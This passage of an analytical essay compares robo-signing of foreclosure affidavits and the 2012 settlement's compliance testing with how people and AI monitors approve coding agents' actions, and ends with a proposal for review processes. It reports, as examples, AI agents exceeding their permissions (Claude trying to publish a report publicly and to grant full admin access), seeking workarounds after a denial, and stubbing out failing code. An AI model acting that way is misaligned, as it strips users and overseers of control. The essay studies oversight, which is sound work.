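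The samples were usually large enough to find a common problem. Reviewers aimed for 95 percent confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points, assuming that 5 percent of files contained an error. The standard formula for the sample size is *n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*², where *p* is the expected error rate, *e* is the margin of error and *z* depends on the confidence level. For a large group of loans, this gives about 320 files if the margin has to hold in only one direction, and about 460 if it has to hold in both.

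For most metrics, a servicer failed if more than 5 percent of the sampled files had an error, so with 320 files it could have 16 errors and pass. A servicer with a true error rate of 10 percent would almost certainly fail, while one with a rate of 6 percent would pass about a quarter of the time.

**Checking the amounts.** Reviewers compared the debt stated in each sampled affidavit with the servicing system. An overstatement counted as an error only if it exceeded $99 or 1 percent of the total debt, whichever was greater. An affidavit for Bradbury's debt of about $80,000 could overstate it by $800 without counting as an error. The mismatches that federal examiners found in 2010 were typically below $500, so most would have passed on any debt above $50,000.

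A tolerance makes sense if the aim is to catch errors that could change the outcome of a case. But it also means a servicer could pass despite many small overcharges. Like Stephan's check, the comparison also could not reveal errors in the servicing system. A different metric partly made up for this by testing whether servicers posted borrowers' payments correctly and on time.

For the sampled affidavits, reviewers also had to say whether the files indicated systemic problems with signers' personal knowledge or with notarization, taking into account any contrary evidence from the servicer. This was hard to judge from the files alone.

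Another metric, "affidavit integrity", addressed robo-signing more directly. Its stated standard required signers to know the relevant facts and properly review each affidavit before signing. But reviewers checked only for evidence of documented policies and procedures that would provide reasonable assurance of this, and they checked only once a year. GMAC's 2006 directive might well have passed that check.

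The annual staffing test had the same weakness. It checked for policies on forecasting and training, and for evidence that employees had been trained. It did not set a maximum number of affidavits per signer or compare output with hours worked, although the notarization records would have made that comparison fairly easy.

The agreement allowed Smith to interview employees where reasonably necessary. He could have made Cox's questions to Stephan part of the yearly test.

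### What followed a failure

A servicer that exceeded an error threshold had committed only a "potential violation". It met with a committee of state and federal officials and wrote a plan, which Smith had to approve, to correct the cause. It also had to compensate borrowers who had suffered material harm and, if the errors were widespread, look for victims outside the sample.

Testing resumed after the servicer completed the plan. If the servicer passed and Smith confirmed the result, the violation was cured and nobody could seek a penalty for it. A servicer that failed the same metric again in that quarter or the next faced a court order or a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum rose to $5 million for repeated, widespread failures on three metrics, including one on how affidavits were prepared.

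These penalties could have made it unprofitable to skip the review. In the earlier example of a servicer with 10,000 foreclosures a month, skipping the review saved about $46,500 a month, so a $1 million fine would equal almost two years of savings. But the servicer would be fined only if it was caught, failed to fix the problem and then lost in court. For a first failure, it had to pay only for the repairs and any compensation.

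The right to cure also had advantages. It encouraged servicers to report their own failures, and some of the corrections were substantial. Ocwen, which had taken over part of GMAC's portfolio, failed a test of how quickly it told borrowers that their loan modification applications were missing documents. In response, it hired about 175 full-time employees, introduced daily reports on late letters and appointed a new manager.

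### The monitor's results

Smith's first round of tests found three failures across the five original servicers through the end of 2012, according to National Mortgage Professional's *National Settlement Monitor* (2013). In the third quarter of 2015, the last one tested, Bank of America, Chase, Citi, Wells Fargo and Ditech, which had bought some of GMAC's loans, passed all 156 tests they took. Smith's team spent about 21,000 hours on that quarter's tests, or about 135 per test.

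This is good evidence that the servicers had improved in ways the metrics could measure. But a servicer might have met one of the standards without improving on its earlier record. That standard set a limit of 1 percent on sales that should not have happened, such as sales of homes whose owners were in a trial loan modification or protected by bankruptcy law. When servicers compensated borrowers, they had put about 0.6 percent of completed foreclosures from 2009 and 2010 into similar categories, though the definitions differ.

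Smith printed error rates only for failures, so readers of his final report cannot tell a servicer with no errors from one just below the limit. Only Citi and Wells Fargo took the annual affidavit integrity test that quarter. Both passed, which meant they had suitable written policies.

### Ocwen's own testers

The system depended on the internal review groups. In May 2014 an Ocwen employee told a member of the oversight committee that the company's group had serious deficiencies in how it selected loans for testing, according to National Mortgage News' *Mortgage Monitor Launches Investigation of Ocwen*. American Banker's *Ocwen's Internal Review Is 'Independent,' Settlement Monitor Says* reported an accusation that the group had failed to pick files at random. A review of hand-picked files can mislead even if the reviewer grades every file honestly.

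Smith's team read documents and interviewed Ocwen staff. He concluded that he could not rely on the group's work for the first half of 2014, according to the Office of Mortgage Settlement Oversight's *Continued Oversight*. He hired the accounting firm McGladrey to repeat the tests he considered most at risk.

*Ocwen Compliance Update* (Smith, 2015) reports that McGladrey reached the same verdict as Ocwen in 11 of 13 retests. On the test for missing documents in modification applications, Ocwen had reported an error rate of 3.73 percent, a comfortable pass, but McGladrey found 11.86 percent, a failure. The other changed verdict turned a narrow failure into a pass by a single loan.

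Most of the disputed results held up, with one serious exception. McGladrey did not retest the affidavit metrics, so its work doesn't show whether the signing rules were followed. By August 2015, Ocwen had replaced the executive who ran the group, and Smith considered the group sufficiently independent and competent.

Ocwen's employee could go to outside officials with the power to order new tests, unlike the Wells Fargo employees who had complained about their workload.

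**Letters with the wrong dates.** In October 2014, New York's financial regulator accused Ocwen of sending borrowers letters dated earlier than they were mailed. Some letters denied a loan modification and gave the borrower 30 days to appeal, but arrived after the 30 days had passed. According to The MReport, about 7,000 borrowers received misdated foreclosure notices.

Ocwen traced the problem to a programming error in the way it filled in letter templates, and to poor oversight of the vendors that printed and mailed the letters. As in robo-signing, an automated process produced legal notices in bulk and nobody effectively compared them with the facts, though this problem didn't require anyone to sign anything falsely.

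The dates affected seven of the settlement's metrics, several of which measured timeliness. A reviewer who relied on the date printed on a late letter would think it was on time. Ocwen agreed to extend Smith's review of those metrics through 2017. It also had to audit its printing and mailing vendors on site.

### After the settlement expired

The servicing standards applied to the original servicers for only three and a half years. After that, they still had to follow the CFPB's rules, which had taken effect in January 2014 and covered the wider industry. These rules require most servicers to maintain policies and procedures reasonably designed to ensure that their foreclosure filings are accurate and lawful. They generally bar servicers from starting a foreclosure until the borrower is more than 120 days behind on payments, and they restrict foreclosure while the servicer considers a complete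 application for help.

The waiting period and the limits on foreclosure during an application are useful because a borrower or a judge can check compliance from dates and documents. The rule on accurate filings is harder to enforce because it focuses on policies, sets no minimum review time for a signer, and, in the CFPB's view, does not let borrowers sue over a violation.

### New York's lawyers

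New York's court system tried to get law firms to check foreclosure papers again. In October 2010, it began requiring a lender's lawyer in a residential foreclosure to file a signed affirmation. The lawyer had to name the lender's representatives who had reviewed the records and confirmed the facts, and to vouch for the papers after a reasonable inquiry. New Jersey adopted a similar requirement that December. Florida's supreme court had taken a different approach in February 2010, requiring the lender to verify the complaint under oath, which added another document to the workload of the lender's signers.

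The New York rule went further than the ordinary duty of reasonable inquiry because it specified whom lawyers had to ask. A lawyer who followed it could not rely on a vendor's data alone, as Doyle had in the Taylors' case. But the lawyer still had to trust that the lender's employee had read the records, and the rule did not give the lawyer access to the account.

New foreclosure cases in New York fell from more than 40,000 in 2010 to fewer than 20,000 in 2011. Foreclosure activity nationwide fell by about a third that year as servicers sorted out their paperwork. New York's drop was much steeper, so the affirmation probably had a substantial effect of its own. The difference suggests that many lawyers or their clients were not ready to vouch for their cases.

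Some lenders delayed the affirmation. It was due when the lawyer asked the court to assign a judge, and that request also led to a settlement conference with the borrower. A lender could put off both by filing a complaint and waiting to make the request. Legal aid lawyers called the resulting backlog a "shadow docket". Borrowers on it had an open foreclosure case and a growing debt, but no conference where they could negotiate.

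In August 2013, a new state law closed this gap by requiring a similar certificate with the complaint. New cases rose back above 40,000 that year and stayed there in 2014. The recovery may have come because servicers improved their records enough for lawyers to sign honestly, or because lawyers grew used to signing. The number of filings can't show which explanation is right, and nobody published a comparison of the affirmed facts with borrowers' accounts.

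### Robo-signing in other documents

Robo-signing recurred most clearly at Chase. Since December 2011, a bankruptcy rule had required lenders to notify borrowers and the court when mortgage payments changed. In a March 2015 settlement with the Justice Department, Chase acknowledged that people who had not reviewed the notices had improperly signed more than 50,000 of them under penalty of perjury. More than 25,000 carried the names of former employees or of employees who had no part in checking them. Chase agreed to provide more than $50 million in payments, credits and other relief.

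The 2012 settlement covered sworn statements in bankruptcy. Its metrics tested the proof of claim and the affidavit supporting a motion to lift the stay, but not payment change notices. Chase could therefore pass the tests while employees elsewhere in its mortgage business signed in much the same way as before.

Consumer debt collection was even more prone to signing without review, because the debts are smaller and a careful review costs more relative to what the collector hopes to recover. In July 2014, the CFPB sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm, alleging that one of its lawyers had signed more than 130,000 lawsuits in two years. That is about 260 per working day, which leaves less than two minutes for each in an eight-hour day. In 2015, the firm agreed to pay $3.1 million.

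That July, Chase agreed to stop collecting on more than 528,000 credit card accounts and to pay at least $50 million in refunds, after regulators found that it had robo-signed court documents and sold debts with inaccurate information. In September, the CFPB acted against the country's two largest debt buyers, Encore Capital and Portfolio Recovery Associates, partly over affidavits whose signers had not reviewed the records. In 2017, the bureau penalized Transworld Systems, which collected private student loans, for affidavits in which employees falsely claimed personal knowledge of the debts.

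The orders against the two debt buyers did not fully hold. Encore agreed to a $15 million penalty in 2020 to settle claims that it had violated its order, including by suing people without the required documents. In 2023, Portfolio Recovery Associates agreed to pay more than $24 million over violations of its order. The CFPB has since cut back enforcement sharply, so a shortage of newer federal cases would be weak evidence that the practice has stopped.

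### Who was held liable

Companies paid nearly all the money. Smith reported that the original servicers gave 640,000 borrowers $51 billion in loan modifications, debt forgiveness and other relief. The relief cost them less than that, because the total includes refinancing and debts they would never have collected in full. GMAC Mortgage went bankrupt in 2012.

Few executives faced personal consequences. Lorraine Brown of DocX went to prison, but no senior executive of the five large servicers did over robo-signing. A $150 million settlement with New York in December 2014 required William Erbey to step down as Ocwen's chairman. The settlement also dealt with conflicts of interest between Ocwen and companies connected to him.

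Some lawyers who ran high-volume foreclosure firms lost their businesses or their licenses. Steven Baum's firm, the largest of its kind in New York, closed after Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stopped sending it work. In 2012, Baum and the firm agreed to pay $4 million, and he stopped representing lenders in foreclosures for two years. Florida's supreme court disbarred David Stern in 2014. Lawyers were easier to hold accountable than bank managers because courts license them and their names are on the filings.

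Signers mostly escaped punishment, although Ohio's attorney general sued Stephan along with GMAC in October 2010. There is a good argument for leniency toward people with little training and no power over their workload, particularly since a servicer could have replaced any who refused to sign. But the leniency left signers with little reason to risk their jobs by objecting.

The argument for leniency is much weaker for the managers who set the workload. The settlement's fines applied to servicers, and its staffing rule made no named manager responsible for giving signers enough time. The HUD Office of Inspector General did not publicly name the Wells Fargo managers who had stopped the attempt to read every affidavit.

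## People who approve the actions of AI agents

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and runs software. If a programmer asks it to fix a login page, it may read the project's files, edit several of them, run commands, test the result and try again without further instructions. Most of the evidence on how people approve agents' actions comes from coding, because programmers were among the first to use agents in large numbers. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for almost half of the agent actions on the interface the company sells to developers. Anthropic makes the coding agent Claude Code, and OpenAI makes a rival called Codex.

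### Where a person can step in

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result.

When an agent reaches a limit set in advance, it usually asks the user for approval. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Codex works inside a sandbox that restricts where it can write and whether it can reach the internet, and it asks when it needs to go beyond those limits. According to OpenAI, the user can approve a single action or all actions of that type for the rest of the session.

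An approval prompt gives the user a last chance to stop an action, but it shows only one step, and often only the text of a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a prompt for permission to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

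A plan is easier to read. The agent describes what it intends to do, and the user can change or reject the plan before any work starts. But an agent makes many decisions only when it runs into something unexpected, so a sensible plan can still lead to a wrong result.

Programmers can also wait and review the finished code. The agent submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that people can inspect before merging them into the main project. The reviewer can see everything that changed but has to take it in all at once, usually without having followed the work.

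The remaining option is to let the agent run and interrupt it when something goes wrong. This takes little effort, but the user has to be watching when it does. One person interviewed by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) for *Looks Fine to Me* scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked in the background.

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began using a second AI model instead of a person to approve or block agents' actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a separate agent approves or denies requests to leave the sandbox. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and in October the company announced the same change for most of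 its other apps. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What approval rates can show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. By August, the company's figure was 97 percent. Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts behind either figure, so it is hard to tell whether users became less careful or the agent proposed fewer bad actions.

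A high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is careless, and a worse reviewer can have a lower rate than a better one. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and the user should refuse five of those requests. A perfect reviewer approves 99.5 percent of them. A user who refuses 30 requests at random approves 97 percent, but has only a 3 percent chance of stopping any particular bad action.

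One way to tell these reviewers apart is to seed errors, placing known mistakes among the real items. If people refuse seeded dangerous actions no more often than ordinary ones, their review is empty, whatever the overall approval rate. Approvals that arrive faster than anyone could read the requests are also a sign of empty review. Someone can also ask the reviewers what they look at, as Cox asked Stephan.

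Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. Many of the plan rejections probably expressed a preference rather than a response to an error, but the difference suggests that people read a plan more closely than a command.

Users' settings are better evidence that many had stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off entirely. In the study of mishandled files, user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports, and in 80 of those the user had allowed actions to run automatically. Some users accepted this risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

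Switching off approval prompts is riskier than reading them carefully, but it is more honest than robo-signing them because it leaves no record of approvals suggesting that a person checked each step.

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had changed how they supervised the agent rather than given up on oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead emphasized that experienced users didn't intervene much more often.

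Both readings fit the data. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but part of the increase may be because users who have switched off prompts can no longer correct the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it. People also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In Anthropic's sample, 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these proportions hold for experienced users, they correct the agent in about 3 percent of turns. Some of them are therefore paying attention, but the data don't show whether they step in when it matters.

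*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular software projects. The published counts imply that 12,975 of them, or 39 percent, received a recorded review. Only other agents reviewed 7,625 of these, while a person took part in reviewing the remaining 5,350, or 16 percent of all the pull requests. The true share reviewed by a person is probably higher, since a maintainer can read code without leaving a comment.

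People who do comment on agents' code don't seem to approve it without examining it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on code written by people. Reviewers may have been more careful with the AI-written code, or it may have needed more work.

### Experiments on catching mistakes

Several experiments have measured how often people notice an agent's mistakes.

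| Study | Reviewers | What they had to catch | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | Hidden defects in code that passed the basic tests | 39% |

The two rates are not directly comparable because reviewing a short program for several minutes is a different task from answering one prompt among dozens.

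Anthropic's testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a dangerous command, and 910 of the 1,053 testers approved it. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and missed six that the testers stopped.

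The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit may explain the decline, though people who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. The testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, so long sessions cannot be the main reason for the misses.

The experiment probably understates how well people review an agent's actions. Anthropic was testing its own replacement for human approval, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. Still, they refused the dangerous command about four and a half times as often as ordinary users refuse ordinary prompts. The comparison is loose because the groups differ, but it suggests that the testers' review was very weak but had some effect.

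The automatic check also makes mistakes. In March, Anthropic reported that the check had missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The company said auto mode was arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action, though the testers' results suggest that few people do.

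Dissanayake and colleagues asked people to build small Python functions with a coding agent. Each participant completed six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained a defect that the basic tests did not detect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects.

In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did at least one further check, such as running the code or asking the agent a question. But in 23 cases they checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example. One function added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A test with a canceled charge looked sensible but could not reveal the error. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced a result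 that exposed the defect but didn't recognize what it meant.

Participants were usually confident even when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of those tasks. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. After they saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of defects fixed rose from 28 percent to 51 percent. They were no more likely to run extra checks in the second round, but their checks were better targeted.

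**A reasonable-looking process**

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and made one up, and only three participants noticed.

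In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. The third study compared the standard display with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Reviewers' accuracy was 73 percent with the standard display and 77 percent with the new one. The published averages imply that reviewers caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. The new display helped reviewers find errors faster but also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer.

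Involving people earlier does not reliably solve this problem. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) found that people could repair flawed plans and correct wrong steps, but taking part did not make their trust match the agent's performance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested rules that users wrote in advance to allow certain actions, forbid others or require a prompt. Under these rules, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, and users had personally approved 133 of them.

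### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude as they converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

The work came to about 49,000 lines a day. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 97 hours to read one day's lines. This estimate is too low, because the finished change added 1,009,272 lines, or about 184 hours of reading for each day of work. One engineer would have needed roughly a year to read it all.

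Approving the work in small pieces would not have helped. The project's history contains 6,502 changes, not counting merges. In 11 eight-hour days, Sumner would have had 49 seconds for each, less than Stephan's 72 seconds per document.

Sumner relied heavily on Bun's existing test suite, which checks whether the software behaves as expected. The suite did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so it worked on the new version too. On one type of computer, it ran 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six supported platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

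At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Among other errors, they caught code that would have released the same piece of memory twice. When the agents repeated a mistake, such as replacing functions that didn't work with empty placeholders, Sumner changed their instructions to stop it.

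Sumner also read the translation guide, monitored the agents' output, checked whether the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and compared a lot of the old and new code side by side. This gave Bun a substantive human review of the process and part of the code, which is very different from approving a million lines without reading them.

The tests were the most independent check because they existed before the rewrite. The AI reviewers had separate instructions and looked at each change afresh, but they could still miss the same mistakes as the copies of Claude that wrote the code.

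Some errors got through. The rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that had worked before, and the team has since fixed them. In one case, Rust removed a line from the release version because it looked like a debugging check, even though the line also did necessary work. The debugging version worked normally. But the rewrite also fixed 128 bugs in the old version.

Bun was unusually easy to check because the old program showed exactly how the new one should behave. An agent that builds something new may have nothing to compare its work against, and if it writes its own tests, the code and the tests can reflect the same misunderstanding.

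### The causes of robo-signing, compared

Foreclosure signers had too many files to review in the time they had, while people who approve an agent's actions may have enough time but stop paying attention. A signer with hundreds of files a day could not have spent 15 minutes on each. Many approval prompts take only seconds to read, and someone who spends 20 seconds on each of 200 prompts a day needs a little over an hour. But Anthropic's testers stopped noticing dangerous commands long before they would have run out of time. Users are also exposed to prompts for long periods. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

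Finished code is more like the foreclosure files, because the people available may not be able to read it all. Bun would have needed about 23 people reading full-time during the 11 days. A mortgage servicer could hire more signers at a modest cost, but a company that hires people to read everything its agents write loses much of the labor savings it hoped for.

Deadlines probably matter, though the evidence is weaker than the Wells Fargo emails. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Dissanayake et al., 2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may have more to do with fatigue and pressure to deliver than with growing trust. One interviewee said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." An unanswered prompt can also hold up the agent's work, so even a user without a deadline has a reason to answer quickly.

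The comparison with robo-signing holds very well for **reliance on an earlier check**. Signers at Bank of America and Chase trusted that colleagues had checked the facts. The Python programmers were warned against this kind of reliance in their instructions, but some still trusted the basic tests. One said of the tests and the automatic check that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Others asked the agent to check its own work, which can help but relies on the agent to find its own wrong assumptions.

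Reviewers in both settings also seem to check less carefully when they **rarely see errors**. In the same study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second group had six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. But it fits what users said in interviews. One described becoming "mindless" once the agent had proved itself. A foreclosure signer who found nothing wrong for days would also have been tempted to pay less attention.

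**The inability to refuse** is the weakest parallel. A user can normally reject an action with one keystroke, and none of these studies describes a manager ordering people to stop reading, as happened at Wells Fargo. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission, so one refusal may not be enough. Some participants in the browser studies wanted to suggest an alternative, but the prompt let them only accept or reject. A programmer whose employer expects the output of someone using agents may also have less freedom to refuse in practice.

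### How approving an agent differs from signing an affidavit

A user who clicks "approve" lets the agent continue but doesn't swear to anything. Someone who approves a change to a scratch file without reading it has deceived nobody and may have made a sensible choice. But without an oath, lawyers have no sworn statement to test, and the user has no reason to fear a perjury charge. An approval becomes more like an affidavit when other people rely on it, for instance if a company assures its customers that a person reviews every change.

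A coding agent can keep every command, and the surrounding software can record when the prompt appeared and how quickly the user answered. GMAC kept no comparable log of what Stephan looked at. However, a log of clicks and keystrokes can mislead. In the Python study, the people who fixed a hidden defect spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who measured activity might have rated them as less engaged. Long logs can also make review harder. Participants in the browser studies found the agent's record of its own steps tiring to read.

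Most agent actions can probably be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions on its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A family may never recover a home sold at auction, but programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. It is therefore reasonable to let agents take many actions without asking for approval and to review the results later.

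But at that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take eight irreversible ones. The estimate also comes from an AI model that judged individual actions, often with little information about the system around them. People can undo a mistake only after someone notices it. The billing function that ignored refunds would have been easy to correct, but it could have overcharged customers for months before anyone noticed.

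AI agents' errors are more varied than those in foreclosure affidavits, and so harder to anticipate. An affidavit had much the same blanks every time, so a careful signer could learn where mistakes tended to occur. At Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another time, a user asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant full administrative control. Auto mode stopped both actions. Either command could be legitimate in another context, so a reviewer has to know what the user asked for and what the command would affect.

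*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with actions that seem acceptable individually but together break a rule. A person who sees one prompt at a time may approve each step correctly and still let the agent break the rule.

Finally, the reviewer may lack the expertise to check the agent's work. Stephan understood mortgage accounts, but a programmer may receive code that they could not have written. In the Python study, beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people respectively, but the pattern is unsurprising. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

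AI reviewers can also find errors that people miss. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer found 64 percent of the bugs that had been discovered only after the code was merged. A person who defers to another AI model on a technical question may therefore make fewer mistakes than one who trusts their own judgment.

People keep a clearer advantage over agents when the question is what they themselves want. Tickets to the Seattle Aquarium cost different amounts on different days, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation: the average price, the highest price, or the weekend price. The agent could not have determined which one to use from the website's prices alone.

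## Designing human review that can still stop something

A company that wants people to check its AI agents should first work out how much those people can check, and then decide how much the agents may do. The mortgage servicers took on the foreclosures first, and each affidavit got whatever time was left.

The number of items reviewed, multiplied by the minutes each one needs, cannot exceed the minutes the reviewers have. Suppose an electricity company uses AI agents to correct customers' bills, and the agents propose 2,000 changes a day. Five employees can each spend six hours a day reviewing them, or 1,800 minutes in total. A proper review takes ten minutes, because the reviewer has to open the account, look up the meter readings and read the customer's recent messages. At that rate, the team can review 180 changes a day. If it had to approve all 2,000, it would have 54 seconds for each.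 Reviewing them all properly would take 56 people.

The company keeps its five reviewers and chooses what they look at. About 90 of the day's changes would cut off a customer's electricity or send a debt to a collection agency, and these wait until a reviewer approves them. The other 1,910 take effect at once because the company can reverse them. The team reviews a random sample of these, along with some errors planted to test the reviewers.

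| Work | Items a day | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnections and debt referrals | 90 | 900 |
| Random sample of other changes | 59 | 590 |
| Seeded errors | 11 | 110 |
| Reserve for following up mistakes and for busy days | | 200 |
| Total | 160 | 1,800 |

When the reserve runs out, the remaining disconnections wait until the next day. If the queue passes a set length, the agents stop proposing new ones. Nobody may shorten the ten minutes in order to clear the queue.

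Holding work is expensive, and a delay can also hurt people, so the company should decide in advance what happens while an item waits. If the item is a disconnection, the electricity stays on. If waiting is dangerous, as with an urgent security repair, a named manager can let the action through, but the record should show that nobody reviewed it.

Managers will also be tempted to drop the limit once the queue grows, as Wells Fargo's did when a few days of careful reading produced a backlog. Someone outside the department should have to approve any change to the minutes per item. Reviewers outside the mortgage industry face similar pressure. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, said one reason people often fail to oversee algorithms well is that they are "on a tight schedule" and "have many cases to review", according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems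 with algorithm oversight* (2025).

### Refusing, recording and signing

A reviewer needs the power to stop an action without first persuading a supervisor. The company should leave approval speed out of performance reviews. It should also assign items at random so that nobody can take their work to the fastest reviewer, as one preparer did at Chase. An agent should not be able to send a refused request to someone else.

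If refusing carries no penalty, a nervous reviewer may refuse too much. Refusing everything would catch every error, but it would be no use to the company. The company can track how often each reviewer refuses items that later prove correct. An occasional mistaken refusal should have no consequences, but a reviewer who refuses half of the correct items needs more training or a different job.

The record should list the evidence the reviewer opened and what it showed. Having the reviewer enter the meter reading from the account before the screen displays the agent's figure is a better check than counting clicks. Anyone who hasn't looked up the reading will have nothing to enter, and an auditor can later compare the entry with the meter. This adds some work to each review, so the ten minutes have to include it.

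**The attestation**, the statement the reviewer signs, should cover only what the reviewer did. A reviewer might attest that they compared the new bill with two meter readings and read the customer's last three messages, but did not check the tariff. Stephan could truthfully have sworn that he had compared a few figures with those in GMAC's system. The court would then have known that he wasn't vouching for the default notice.

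When each person signs a narrow statement covering only what they checked, some facts may go unchecked. The company needs a list of the facts that must be true before a disconnection, and the disconnection should stay blocked until a named person or an automated test has checked each one. This takes more work than one broad signature, but it exposes any unchecked facts before the disconnection.

### Measuring whether reviewers notice

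The 11 errors that the electricity company seeds each day look like ordinary proposals. One might swap two digits of a meter reading, and another might propose disconnecting a household with medical equipment. Software must cancel each one after the reviewer decides, so that a missed error doesn't affect a real customer.

Over 20 working days, the reviewers see 220 seeded errors. If they catch 176, their catch rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A single day includes too few seeded errors to judge any reviewer.

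Reviewers may resent being tested, though telling them in advance that some errors are deliberate should help. The tests also take up 6 percent of their time. The seeded errors may help reviewers stay alert, because the team will come across only one or two real errors a day if 1 percent of real changes are wrong.

A more serious weakness is that seeded errors test reviewers only on the kinds of mistakes their designer thought of. Reviewers can become very good at spotting swapped digits and still miss a wrong tariff. The designer should keep adding mistakes that customers and auditors discover, but the measured catch rate will probably still overstate how often reviewers catch new kinds of error.

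### What a random sample can find

Let *p* be the share of changes that are wrong. Each change in a random sample is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so a sample of *n* changes contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 5 percent of changes are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one error. If only 0.1 percent are wrong, the sample must be about 3,000 to have the same chance. Reviewing that many would take the team 500 hours, or nearly 17 days if it did nothing else. If the team reviewed 59 a day, it would need about 51 working days, and the agents would make about 97 wrong changes in that time.

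The formula also holds only if reviewers recognize every error they see. If they catch 80 percent, the chance of finding at least one error in 59 items when 5 percent are wrong falls to 91 percent, and the team needs 74 items to restore it to 95 percent. At the 13.6 percent catch rate of Anthropic's testers, reviewers would find an error in 59 items only a third of the time. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate unless the company has measured how well its reviewers catch errors.

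The company should also decide, before anyone sees the results, how many errors will stop the agents. In the 2012 mortgage settlement, exceeding an error threshold led to a correction plan, but here the agents stop first. The table shows the chance of a halt on any one day, assuming reviewers catch every error in the sample of 59.

| True error rate | Halt after one error | Halt after three errors |
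|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 45% | 2% |
| 5% | 95% | 57% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 94% |

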